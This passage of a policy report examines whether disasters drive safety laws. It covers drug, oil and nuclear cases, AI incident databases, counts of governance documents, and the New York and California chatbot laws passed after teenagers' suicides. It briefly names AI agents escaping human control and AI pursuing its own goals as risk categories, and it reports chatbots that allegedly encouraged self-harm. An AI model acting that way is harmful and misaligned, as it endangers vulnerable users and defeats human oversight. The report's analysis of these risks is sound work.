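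Some economists think the law did more damage than thalidomide. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson as arguing that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the birth defects, and that it cost lives over six decades by reducing the number of useful new drugs. Glauberman cites the economist Sam Peltzman's estimate that, as of 1973, the law was preventing 25 new compounds a year. Kefauver argued, however, that a useless drug is dangerous too, because patients take it in place of one that works.

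Peltzman's figure depends on how many drugs companies would otherwise have developed, which nobody could observe. But the critics are right that passing bills that were already waiting is dangerous after a scandal, because legislators may adopt a costly provision without asking whether it fits the problem in the news. *Time* reported that few doctors or patients could work out what Congress had just enacted.

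### The Exxon Valdez and double hulls

The Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon agreed to pay $900 million in civil claims and $125 million over criminal charges, and the clean-up cost more than $2 billion, according to E&E News' *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes*. Both houses of Congress had passed bills by November but took another nine months to agree on a single text. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990. The act raised penalties for spills, tightened spill-planning rules, and required tankers to have double hulls.

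The Seattle Times' *Battle in Congress* (November 1989) reported that members of Congress had been trying for 15 years to make oil companies build tankers with double hulls or double bottoms. They tended to raise the matter after a big spill, and each time the oil and shipping companies persuaded enough other members to vote against it. Bills on liability and compensation had been failing for almost as long. Alyeska Pipeline's *1990*, a history by the company that runs the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, is misleading when it says that comprehensive oil spill legislation generated little interest in Congress before the Exxon Valdez accident.

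So the central safety requirement, double hulls, was much older than the Exxon Valdez spill. It was still relevant, since Environment Hawaii's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers* cites a Coast Guard estimate that a double hull would have cut the spill by up to 60 percent. A smaller clause is more closely tied to the accident. The ship's captain had been accused of drinking, and the clause lets the Coast Guard check the driving records of people who apply for mariners' licenses.

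The earlier spills count against the timing claim, because they were also sudden, visible and harmful, yet double-hull bills failed after all of them. The size of the 1989 spill is an obvious explanation for why a bill passed that time, but nobody in 1985 could have said how large a spill would have to be for that to happen. The law also worked slowly, because the industry took about 25 years to replace its single-hull ships.

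### A reactor study before Three Mile Island

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a forecast of reactor accident risks, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). It used probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, estimates how likely each step is, and combines the results. Analysts can therefore estimate the likelihood of an accident that has never happened. For example, if a relief valve sticks open once in 100 uses and operators independently misunderstand the problem one time in 20, the two failures will coincide about once in 2,000 uses.

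According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the study had predicted that small leaks of reactor coolant and operator mistakes would contribute significantly to the risk. An outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to a summary that glossed over the uncertainty. The NRC accepted these findings in early 1979 and told its staff to be cautious with the method, which one official recalled as having "a chilling effect".

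About two months later, on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The accident destroyed the reactor but killed nobody at the plant. The NRC then tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning, mostly under powers it already had.

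*The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, written for a project on whether anyone can know in advance what to do about AI, questions whether the Reactor Safety Study really predicted the accident. Many people were already concerned about reactor accidents, and the study made a huge number of small predictions rather than a few prominent ones, so some were likely to resemble whatever accident came first. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives the study more credit, saying it identified key weaknesses that led to the accident, but warns that the good outcome has made the method's success look inevitable.

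The study singled out small leaks and operator error as important, and it could have been wrong about that. The skeptic's objection is therefore weaker here than against a bare list of possible accidents, where it would be fair. Still, one accident could not show that the disputed probabilities were right.

This case counts against a strong version of the content claim, since analysts had described the main kinds of failure four years before the accident. It also gives little support to the neglect claim, because the NRC had doubts about the study's mathematics, some of them justified, and had not been distracted by another recent accident. The accident did more than four years of argument to make the study credible.

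| Disaster | Harm | Rules that followed | Already proposed or analyzed | Closely tied to the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | Wider control of drugs, cosmetics and devices | Proof of safety before sale |
| Thalidomide, news in US from July 1962 | 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide, 17 in US | Drug Amendments, 1962 | Proof of effectiveness, control of advertising | Informed consent, oversight of trials |
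| Three Mile Island, 1979 | One reactor destroyed | New NRC requirements | Risks of small leaks and operator error | Operator training, control rooms |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil, over $3 billion in costs | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | Double hulls, liability | Checks on mariners' driving records |

### Rules that did not wait for a disaster

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. It required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft as airworthy and investigate accidents. The industry had asked for the law. *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that many people feared chaos as the skies filled with unregulated aircraft, and that companies with commercial interests in flying pushed for safety standards. It adds that their leaders thought the airplane would not reach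 its commercial potential without federal action.

The act is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Aircraft had been crashing for years, so a law on pilots and airworthiness was reactive by this report's definition, even if no single crash produced it. Industry demand explains the law's purpose, but a military accident may have affected its timing. In September 1925, the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, killing 14 people. Army officer Billy Mitchell publicly accused the military of incompetence, and within days Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation policy. The board's advice helped the civil aviation bill pass Congress.

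The Asilomar guidelines are a clearer case of rules that anticipated a risk. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the resulting microbes could spread disease, though none was known to have hurt anyone. In July 1974, leading researchers published a letter in *Science* calling for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

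*The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Katja Grace's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that people cite the meeting as an example of scientists identifying a new technology's dangers in advance and acting to reduce them. The dates support that account but don't show that the precautions prevented any harm. The feared epidemics never came, even after regulators relaxed the rules.

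The circumstances were also unusual. The field was small, and most of the researchers worked at universities or public institutes, so a pause delayed their work but lost them few sales. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants in 1976. Public interest groups took no part, so the scientists had to agree only among themselves. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that the biochemist Paul Berg, one of the organizers, doubted in 2008 that such a conference could happen again.

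### When governments learn from disasters

Lawmakers can pass a new law after a disaster without understanding the disaster. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland distinguishes policy change from policy learning and asks which one disasters produce. The book covers aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes, and Birkland argues that the type of disaster affects the lessons people draw. It also matters who already understands the hazard. Birkland writes that professionals know parts of the United States outside California face serious earthquakes, but that the public is much less aware of this.

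By this distinction, the 1962 law was only partly a case of learning. Thalidomide had revealed that a company could give an untested drug to thousands of patients and call it research, and the law's rules on trials addressed that problem. The effectiveness requirement came from the hearings on drug prices.

The best historical evidence for the neglect claim comes from emergency management. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government rebuilt much of its disaster response around terrorism. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina killed more than a thousand people, and the response was visibly poor. Birkland (2009) asks whether policymakers had learned the "correct" lessons, though he allows that they may have paid too little attention to terrorism before 2001. If so, they were right to shift some attention to it, but shifted too much.

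Even here, the neglect claim explains only part of what happened. New Orleans flooded because its levees failed. A congressional inquiry found that engineers had designed them for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe ones (Bennear 2017, *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*). The engineers made that choice decades before 2001. Bennear finds that inquiries after a crisis all too often conclude that policy had not allowed enough for extreme events.

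Bennear's chapter is in *Policy Shock*, a 2017 book edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener that compares oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. The editors accept that crises can lead to regulation, and *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) draws on a large literature supporting this view. But the responses in the editors' case studies ranged from stricter standards to cosmetic changes that hid inaction.

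Wiener (2014) argued that crises sometimes spur regulatory change. Change is more likely when the event is surprising or has an identifiable victim or villain. People also judge an event against the level of risk they are used to, so an accident may cause more scandal in a safe society than in a dangerous one. To improve the chances of learning from a crisis, the book recommends standing agencies of expert investigators, who can establish its causes before politicians settle on a story about it.

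### What carries over to AI

In the two drug cases and the oil case, much of the eventual law already existed in draft before the disaster, as Kingdon's theory predicts. If AI follows the same pattern, the bills drafted before a major incident will shape the resulting law as much as the incident does, including its rules on harms the incident did not involve. Clauses written in response to the incident will stay useful longer if they also cover other failures. The 1938 safety requirement, for example, still worked in 1960 because Congress had written it for new drugs in general.

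Other parts of this history apply poorly to AI. The FDA recovered almost all of the elixir because it came in bottles, which inspectors could trace through order slips, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded copies. The switch to double hulls could take 25 years because tankers last for decades, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Reactor analysts could use records of similar valves to estimate how often a valve sticks, but no comparable record exists of how often advanced AI agents escape human control. Kelsey already had the power to keep thalidomide off the market when it arrived, while few AI regulators can block a model's release until the company proves it safe.

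Asilomar is especially hard to repeat because the leading AI developers are companies that compete for customers and investors, and they don't all depend on one public body for their funding.

The larger problem is that these cases are famous because laws followed. If an industry has 200 serious accidents in a century and ten of them lead to major laws, a historian who starts from the laws will find an accident behind each one, even though 95 percent of the accidents led to no major law.

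Some accidents that came before the famous ones led to no new law. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner complained that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for years, yet this had not brought about a new law. The tanker spills before 1989 did not bring one about either. In 2010 the explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and caused a much larger spill than the Exxon Valdez, but Congress passed no comparable safety law, although regulators tightened drilling rules themselves.

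The same bias affects which warnings people remember. They remember the 1975 reactor study because an accident soon resembled part of it, and have mostly forgotten studies that predicted accidents that never happened. Estimating how often AI incidents lead to laws, or how often early warnings prove right, requires a full list of incidents or warnings, including incidents that led to no law and warnings that didn't come true.

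## What counts of laws and incidents show

Several organizations keep lists of AI incidents, including the many that led to no law, and researchers have sorted more than 1,000 AI laws and policy documents by the risks they mention. Comparing these lists with the documents can test the claim about the rules' content without starting from famous laws. The comparison is rough because the incident lists depend on news coverage and most of the documents are American.

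### How incident databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database takes reports from contributors, has volunteer editors review them, and groups reports of the same event into one incident (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*). In January 2025 it held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports, or about five reports per incident.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 4,500 reports in AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). AIAAIC includes controversies as well as incidents, so this total is not a count of harms.

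The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find cases in news articles, and so does RiskNet, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built. RiskNet's largest source is a collection of 674 million news articles. Software first picks out articles whose keywords match a list of more than 100 AI terms. A language model then reads those articles and keeps one as an incident only if it identifies who was involved, what kind of event it was, which AI system played a part, and when or where it happened. Finally, software merges reports that seem to describe the same event.

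These requirements exclude some real harms. If chatbots slowly made teenagers lonelier, the harm would have no specific date and perhaps no single company to blame, so RiskNet would probably classify an article about it as discussion. Zhang and colleagues also list faults that earlier researchers found in incident collections, including uneven coverage of sources, unclear boundaries between incidents and uncertain facts.

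Because all these collections depend heavily on published reports, their counts reflect how much attention AI harms get as well as how many occur. Suppose AI software makes 1,000 harmful mistakes in hospitals every year, and 2 percent of them reach a newspaper and then a database. The database gains 20 incidents. The next year, after a scandal, more reporters investigate hospitals and uncover 6 percent of the mistakes. The database gains 60 incidents, although the number of mistakes hasn't changed. If the scandal also prompts legislators to introduce bills, incidents and bills will rise together, and it will look as though an increase in harm led to the bills.

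The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that classifies the AI Incident Database's cases, warns that some sampling bias is inevitable because reporting is voluntary. The bias probably favors harms that outsiders can see. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed 456 of them, and organizations' own monitoring found 24.

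Incident records include especially few events from inside AI companies. The AI Incident Database has classified 988 incidents by timing, and only 22 of them happened before the system was released. Events like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test, will rarely appear in such data unless a company discloses them or an outsider is harmed.

Testing whether harm leads to law also depends on how incidents are dated. The AI Incident Database charts the gap between each incident and the first published report of it, which was eight months for the Florida teenager's death. Legislators could hardly have reacted before the case became news, so a researcher who counts from the date of the death may misjudge whether a law was a response to it.

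### Which risks the documents mention

The list of laws comes from AGORA, the database that supplied the dates of the two California bills. AGORA is a project of CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and emerging technology. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 950 AGORA documents by risk, and a 2026 update of the same name from the MIT AI Risk Repository raised the total above 1,000. The mapping uses a list of 24 risks in seven groups that MIT researchers compiled from earlier work.

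Each document gets a score from 1 to 3 for each risk. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 means it clearly describes measures and procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. A bill that only warns of AI-assisted fraud would score 2 on fraud, but it would score 3 if it also specified how banks must check a caller's identity.

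The scores come from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers chose after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small test for a method used to score a thousand documents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation when it published results from a March 2026 copy of AGORA.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the model has a bias: it tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a document uses the language of governance. This bias matters most for the risk called "governance failure", meaning that oversight does not keep up with AI. A bill that creates an oversight board should count as covering this risk only if it describes how oversight might fail, but the model may count it anyway.

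The five risks that the most documents cover are governance failure, security weaknesses in AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five with the least coverage are the welfare of AI systems, harm from AI agents interacting with each other, the devaluation of human work, the concentration of power, and environmental damage.

These rankings mainly describe what American federal officials and members of Congress have written about AI, including many proposals that never became law. AGORA also generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, such as general fraud laws, which still apply when someone uses a deepfake to commit fraud. A risk that appears in few AGORA documents may therefore be covered by many other laws.

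*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Of these, 332 mention security weaknesses, 267 mention governance failure and 261 mention unreliable performance. Only nine mention harm from interacting agents, and none mentions AI welfare.

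### Do common incidents get more coverage?

If incidents determine which harms rules cover, the kinds of harm with the most incidents should generally appear in the most documents. Rao and colleagues sorted the AI Incident Database's 869 incidents into the same seven groups of risks, so the two rankings can be compared. The table adds up the federal mentions of each risk in a group, so a document that mentions two of those risks counts twice.

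| Group of risks | Share of incidents | Incident rank | Mentions in federal documents | Document rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% | 1 | 209 | 5 |
| AI failures and limitations | 24% | 2 | 594 | 2 |
| Malicious use | 22% | 3 | 402 | 4 |
| Misinformation | 13% | 4 | 132 | 7 |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 5 | 516 | 3 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 6 | 629 | 1 |
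| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7 | 146 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* items, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here the squared differences are 16, 0, 1, 9, 4, 25 and 1, which add up to 56, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 56)/(7 × 48) = 0.

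This apparent refutation of the content claim depends heavily on counting two categories, governance failure and "competitive dynamics", the danger that a race between developers leads them to release unsafe systems. Together they account for most of the mentions of socioeconomic harm, but both are conditions that make harm more likely, and a newspaper could seldom report either as an incident. Without them, socioeconomic harm falls from 629 mentions to 111 and from first place to last, and ρ rises to 0.5. With both included, averaging the mentions per risk, so that groups with more risks get no advantage, gives a ρ of −0.21.

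With only seven groups, ρ would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none of these results comes close. The results still make it unlikely that federal documents simply mirror the incident record, but a moderate link between the two remains possible.

Individual risks are more informative. The AI Incident Database puts 283 of its 988 classified incidents under malicious use. Of these, 193 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 84 are disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns. This leaves about six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Yet either 112 or 160 federal documents mention that last category. The number is unclear because Hung and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels "fraud" and "cyberattacks" in their appendix, where each entry has the other's definition.

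Other rare types of incident also get a good deal of official attention. Security weaknesses in AI systems account for about 1 percent of incidents in Rao and colleagues' data but appear in almost half of the federal documents. Of the 261 incidents of AI failure in the AI Incident Database, 253 involve unreliable systems. The other eight cover all other types of failure, including AI with dangerous capabilities, which 123 documents mention, and AI that pursues its own goals, which 38 mention.

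So federal officials have often written about harms that had rarely made the news. However, only 40 of the 123 of these documents that mention dangerous capabilities describe detailed measures. Rules on such rare harms also aren't necessarily anticipatory, since some of the harms had already occurred.

Common incidents might still get more serious treatment. By Hung and colleagues' counts, documents that mention one of the five most common kinds of incident describe detailed measures in 34 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for all the other risks together. The swapped labels don't affect either number. Differences between the risks could easily account for this slight gap.

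Hung and colleagues and the MIT group propose another explanation for the pattern. Governments regulated security, privacy and transparency before the current wave of AI, so officials had legal concepts and wording ready to use. Harm from interacting AI agents fits no established category, and responsibility for it is hard to assign. If this is right, the least covered risks were neglected because officials had no existing rules to adapt, rather than because recent incidents drew attention away from them. This explanation also fits Kingdon's view that governments adopt the solutions they already have.

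These totals give little direct support to the neglect claim, because they don't show whether attention to one risk fell after an incident involving another. The gaps may still matter. Hung and colleagues compare the documents with a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, who considered several industries highly vulnerable to harm from interacting agents. Finance got the highest possible vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, yet it appears in less than 30 percent of the documents on any group of risks. But banks are already heavily regulated, mostly by laws that AGORA excludes.

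### What developers and researchers expected

Laws might also follow experts' warnings. Rao and colleagues compared the incident record with two sets of predictions. One came from model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. It covered nearly half a million cards on the website Hugging Face. The other came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 research and industry frameworks.

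More than 44 percent of the risks developers mentioned involved discrimination or toxic content, and 37 percent involved AI failures and limitations. Only 4 percent involved malicious use, compared with 17 percent of the risks researchers mentioned and 22 percent of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups overlook fraud and manipulation, perhaps because these depend on human behavior that is hard to foresee.

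The developers' figures come from a small minority of the cards. Only 14 percent had a section on risks, and about 85 percent of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had not filled in the standard template.

Another weakness of the comparison with researchers is that a framework may list fraud once, no matter how many people it harms, while a database counts every reported case. A thousand reported scams would therefore make it look as if researchers had neglected fraud, even if every one of them had predicted it.

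Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18 percent of the risks in researchers' frameworks but 4 percent of incidents in the news. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* recorded no more than three such incidents in any year. Rao and colleagues consider the researchers' greater emphasis on these harms forward-looking, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace to a cause.

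On this point, federal documents resemble the news more than the research. Four of these risks (concentrated power, inequality and worse jobs, devalued human work, and environmental harm) make up about 12 percent of the researchers' list but only 4 percent of the mentions in Hung and colleagues' data. Security weaknesses make up 13 percent of the mentions, compared with 6 percent of the researchers' list and 1 percent of incidents. Officials evidently didn't need a run of AI incidents to write about security, but they have written few federal documents about economic harm despite years of research on it.

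The risks that developers listed also changed between 2022 and 2024. The share involving malicious use rose fourfold and the share involving privacy and security rose sixfold, both from very low levels. Rao and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is the growing number of models that handle images and sound, though developers may instead have been reacting to the news.

### When governments acted

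An independent analyst combined a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 with worldwide news articles and Google search data. The list averages 0.15 regulatory events a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and 1.00 a month afterward, more than six times as many.

ChatGPT's release was a demonstration, and the months after it brought the most favorable sustained news coverage of AI in the whole period. This counts against the idea that governments regulate AI only after frightening news. But the rates correspond to only about 14 events before the release and 37 after it, and we can't tell from a single jump how much was due to the release and how much to other changes at about the same time. The mix of incidents also changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that cases involving AI-generated video, voices and images have increased dramatically since 2022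 and now make up around half of the total.

The analyst also tested whether attention leads to regulation. Once the analysis accounted for Google searches, the amount of news coverage did not improve predictions of regulatory events. That would make sense if news affects regulation only by arousing public interest, but tests of whether public interest predicts regulation were inconclusive. Attention, new capabilities and laws may all have been rising together.

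A clearer result is that search interest predicted more favorable press coverage (p = 0.006), while favorable coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905). Journalists seem to have followed the public's enthusiasm about AI more than they created it. This result does not show whether they also followed public alarm about AI, which matters more for the timing claim.

The same analyst measured how long China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States took to adopt a binding rule after each of six AI milestones, such as the release of ChatGPT. The write-up gives inconsistent medians. In one place, China's median delay is 10.2 months and the EU's is between 32.1 and 62.2 months. In another, China's is 31 months and the EU's is at least 62. The 31-month figure comes from a version that merges milestones, but a median that can triple in this way is weak evidence of how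 fast China usually acts. China is faster than the EU in both versions. The United States and the United Kingdom have no median because most of the milestones still had no binding rule there at the end of 2025.

Some of the individual delays also overlap. China's delay is 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4, but both end in mid-August 2023, when one set of Chinese rules on generative AI took effect. The second delay is shorter because OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, not because China sped up. Much of the work on those rules began before GPT-4 existed.

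The first responses to ChatGPT suggest that how quickly governments act depends heavily on the powers they already have. Italy used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT about 120 days after its release. China proposed its rules after about 170 days, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI after 334. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act after 373 days, though the European Commission had first proposed it in 2021.

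None of these delays starts with a harm, so they measure how quickly governments respond to new capabilities. By the end of 2025, none of the four had a binding rule aimed specifically at protein-prediction systems such as AlphaFold 2, which could pose biosecurity risks. No known disaster has involved such a system. The timing claim would predict this lack of rules, but a government that considered the danger small would also have made none.

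Newer research connects individual bills with earlier events. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether each of 99 AI bills had passed. Of these, 38 had passed and 61 had failed. They scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a model gets right.

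A rule based only on whether a bill was in the US Congress scored 0.86. Models given only the bill's text scored 0.80, and models also given a list of dated events from before the decision scored 0.89. That is a small gain over the simple rule, equivalent to getting two or three more of the passed bills right. All of the improvement from adding events came from the 36 percent of bills that had any on record.

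Those events can be hearings, announcements or earlier policies as well as incidents. Hindsight is also a problem, because an analyst who knows that a bill passed is likely to look for events that explain why, and may never write about a similar event that came before a failed bill. When researchers checked the events for a sample of 50 policies, they found support for 289 events, but for 229 of those the support came from analyses published after the date of the bill. The 64 percent could mean that most bills follow no notable event, or that nobody wrote the events down.

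### How much a mention is worth

A count of documents gives a minor clause the same weight as a major law. For example, Hung and colleagues' data include a section of a flood-forecasting act that took 664 days to become law. The section creates research fellowships at the National Weather Service and names AI as a possible research topic, but it counts as much as a presidential order that covers the whole government.

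Even detailed rules may have no force. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores how governance documents address each risk on a list. Only 2 percent of the scores are for provisions backed by enforcement, and nearly all of those are in two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Enforceable rules are therefore rare for familiar and unfamiliar risks alike.

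Mumtaz and colleagues looked for signs that such provisions work when something goes wrong. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and other cases that did not suit their purpose, leaving 480. They then used automated text analysis to search the reports for evidence that organizations had met nine requirements from the EU's AI Act, the EU's data protection law, and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

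In 77 percent of the incidents, there was no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a system goes on sale. The system was recalled, suspended or withdrawn in 57.5 percent of cases, usually after the harm had occurred and under outside pressure. Signs of continuous monitoring appeared in only 9.4 percent.

These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, after many of the incidents, and the requirement applies only to high-risk systems. News reports also rarely describe a company's internal monitoring. For data protection law, there was too little evidence to judge 92 percent of the relevant cases.

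Of the incidents that organizations found themselves, 87.5 percent showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring requirement, compared with 5.3 percent of those that outsiders found. But the researchers used how an incident came to light as one of their signs of monitoring, so some of this difference results from the method. The 87.5 percent figure is also based on only 24 incidents.

Mumtaz and colleagues point out that the database probably misses many problems that companies find and fix before anyone else notices. Incident counts can also miss the harm that a successful rule prevents. Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide under a 1938 requirement for evidence of safety, which spared the United States most of the birth defects that occurred elsewhere. An American incident database would have recorded only 17 cases, and an analyst comparing laws with incidents could have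 concluded that the requirement addressed a minor risk.

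## Laws and product changes that followed visible harms

Successive drafts of the same bill can sometimes show whether a particular event changed a particular law, which a count of documents can't. Two drafts from New York's legislature are nearly ideal for this, because a senator introduced one before the Florida teenager's death became news and the other after.

### A New York bill before and after the lawsuit

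The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9381* (2024), introduced by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez in May 2024, would have stopped companies from disclaiming liability when their chatbots gave people wrong information, and required them to ensure that a chatbot's answers matched their official policies and product details. It doesn't mention companion chatbots or self-harm, and seems to respond to a different incident. Three months earlier, a Canadian tribunal had ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The bill never left committee.

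The Florida boy, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, had died that February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October, and Gonzalez reintroduced her bill the following February. The new version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), kept the old clauses on wrong information and added several pages on companion chatbots. If a user expressed thoughts of self-harm, the company would have had to lock them out for at least 24 hours and show them how to reach a crisis service. Minors would have needed a parent's consent. A company that broke the rules on minors would have been strictly liable if a child then came to harm, so the family would not have had to prove negligence.

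The state budget of May 2025 included little of this, leaving out the lockout, parental consent and strict liability. It requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least once a day and every three hours in long conversations.

*Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (New York State Senate, 2025) traces these rules to two bills from 2024 and also mentions recent news stories. But one of those bills, S9381, contained neither of the duties that became law. Before the lawsuit, Gonzalez was already interested in chatbots and chaired the relevant committee, but the content of the rules came afterward. This is better evidence for the content claim than any of the drug or oil laws provide.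 The timing is harder to attribute to the lawsuit, because New York passes a budget every spring.

Journalists had linked a companion chatbot to a death before Setzer's. In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported the suicide of a man who had spent weeks discussing his fears about climate change with a chatbot. No American state responded with a law on companion chatbots. According to Mondaq, New York became the first state to require certain safeguards for them when its law took effect on November 5, 2025. The Florida case had a child victim, an American defendant and a parent willing to campaign, so it fits Wiener's point about identifiable victims.

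### California's first chatbot law

Garcia held a press conference with Senator Padilla to support SB 243 and testified at several hearings. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis also describes a second family's case, in which chatbots brought up self-harm with an autistic 17-year-old and encouraged him to fight his parents.

The analysis presents the ban on unpredictable rewards and other ways of increasing engagement as a response to the addictive nature of chatbots. Most of its evidence for that addictiveness was warnings from researchers and OpenAI. It justifies the suicide protocol by "the tragic incidents of self-harm and suicide by users." The bill therefore began with one main clause based largely on warnings and another based on harm.

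Only the second became law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill and remove its requirement for independent audits.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had opposed both clauses on free speech grounds, but its argument suggests why the suicide protocol requirement was easier to defend. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, so the government must show that such a law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. EFF called the protocol requirement vague but conceded that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest. It doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify restricting how adults use them. Past harm may therefore shape a law's content even when legislators are thinking about future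 harm, because a law that addresses past harm is easier to defend in court.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is still somewhat broader than the Florida case. Its suicide protocol protects adults as well as children. For users they know to be minors, operators must provide a reminder every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minors to engage in sexual conduct. But the rules on sexual content also respond to the Florida lawsuit, which described sexualized conversations. People injured by violations can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

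A second death became news while the bill was pending. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and in August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The Senate passed SB 243 by 28 votes to 5 in June and approved the final version by 33 to 3 in September. The Raine case may have won over some senators, but the final version was also weaker. The case did not lead legislators to restore the audits or the engagement clause.

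Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, about 12 months after the Florida lawsuit and 19 months after Setzer's death. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence. Newsom promised to develop another bill in 2026.

### A broader law with a victim's name

The promised bill followed a ballot measure on chatbot rules that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed in California in January 2026. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* called the alliance surprising, since OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that the group co-sponsored. The partners dropped the measure after other child-safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the legislature. Padilla and two colleagues then built on the measure's framework in a pair of bills,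 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Raine, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, about a year after the Raine lawsuit. Some of its provisions respond directly to deaths like his. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if they fail to act.

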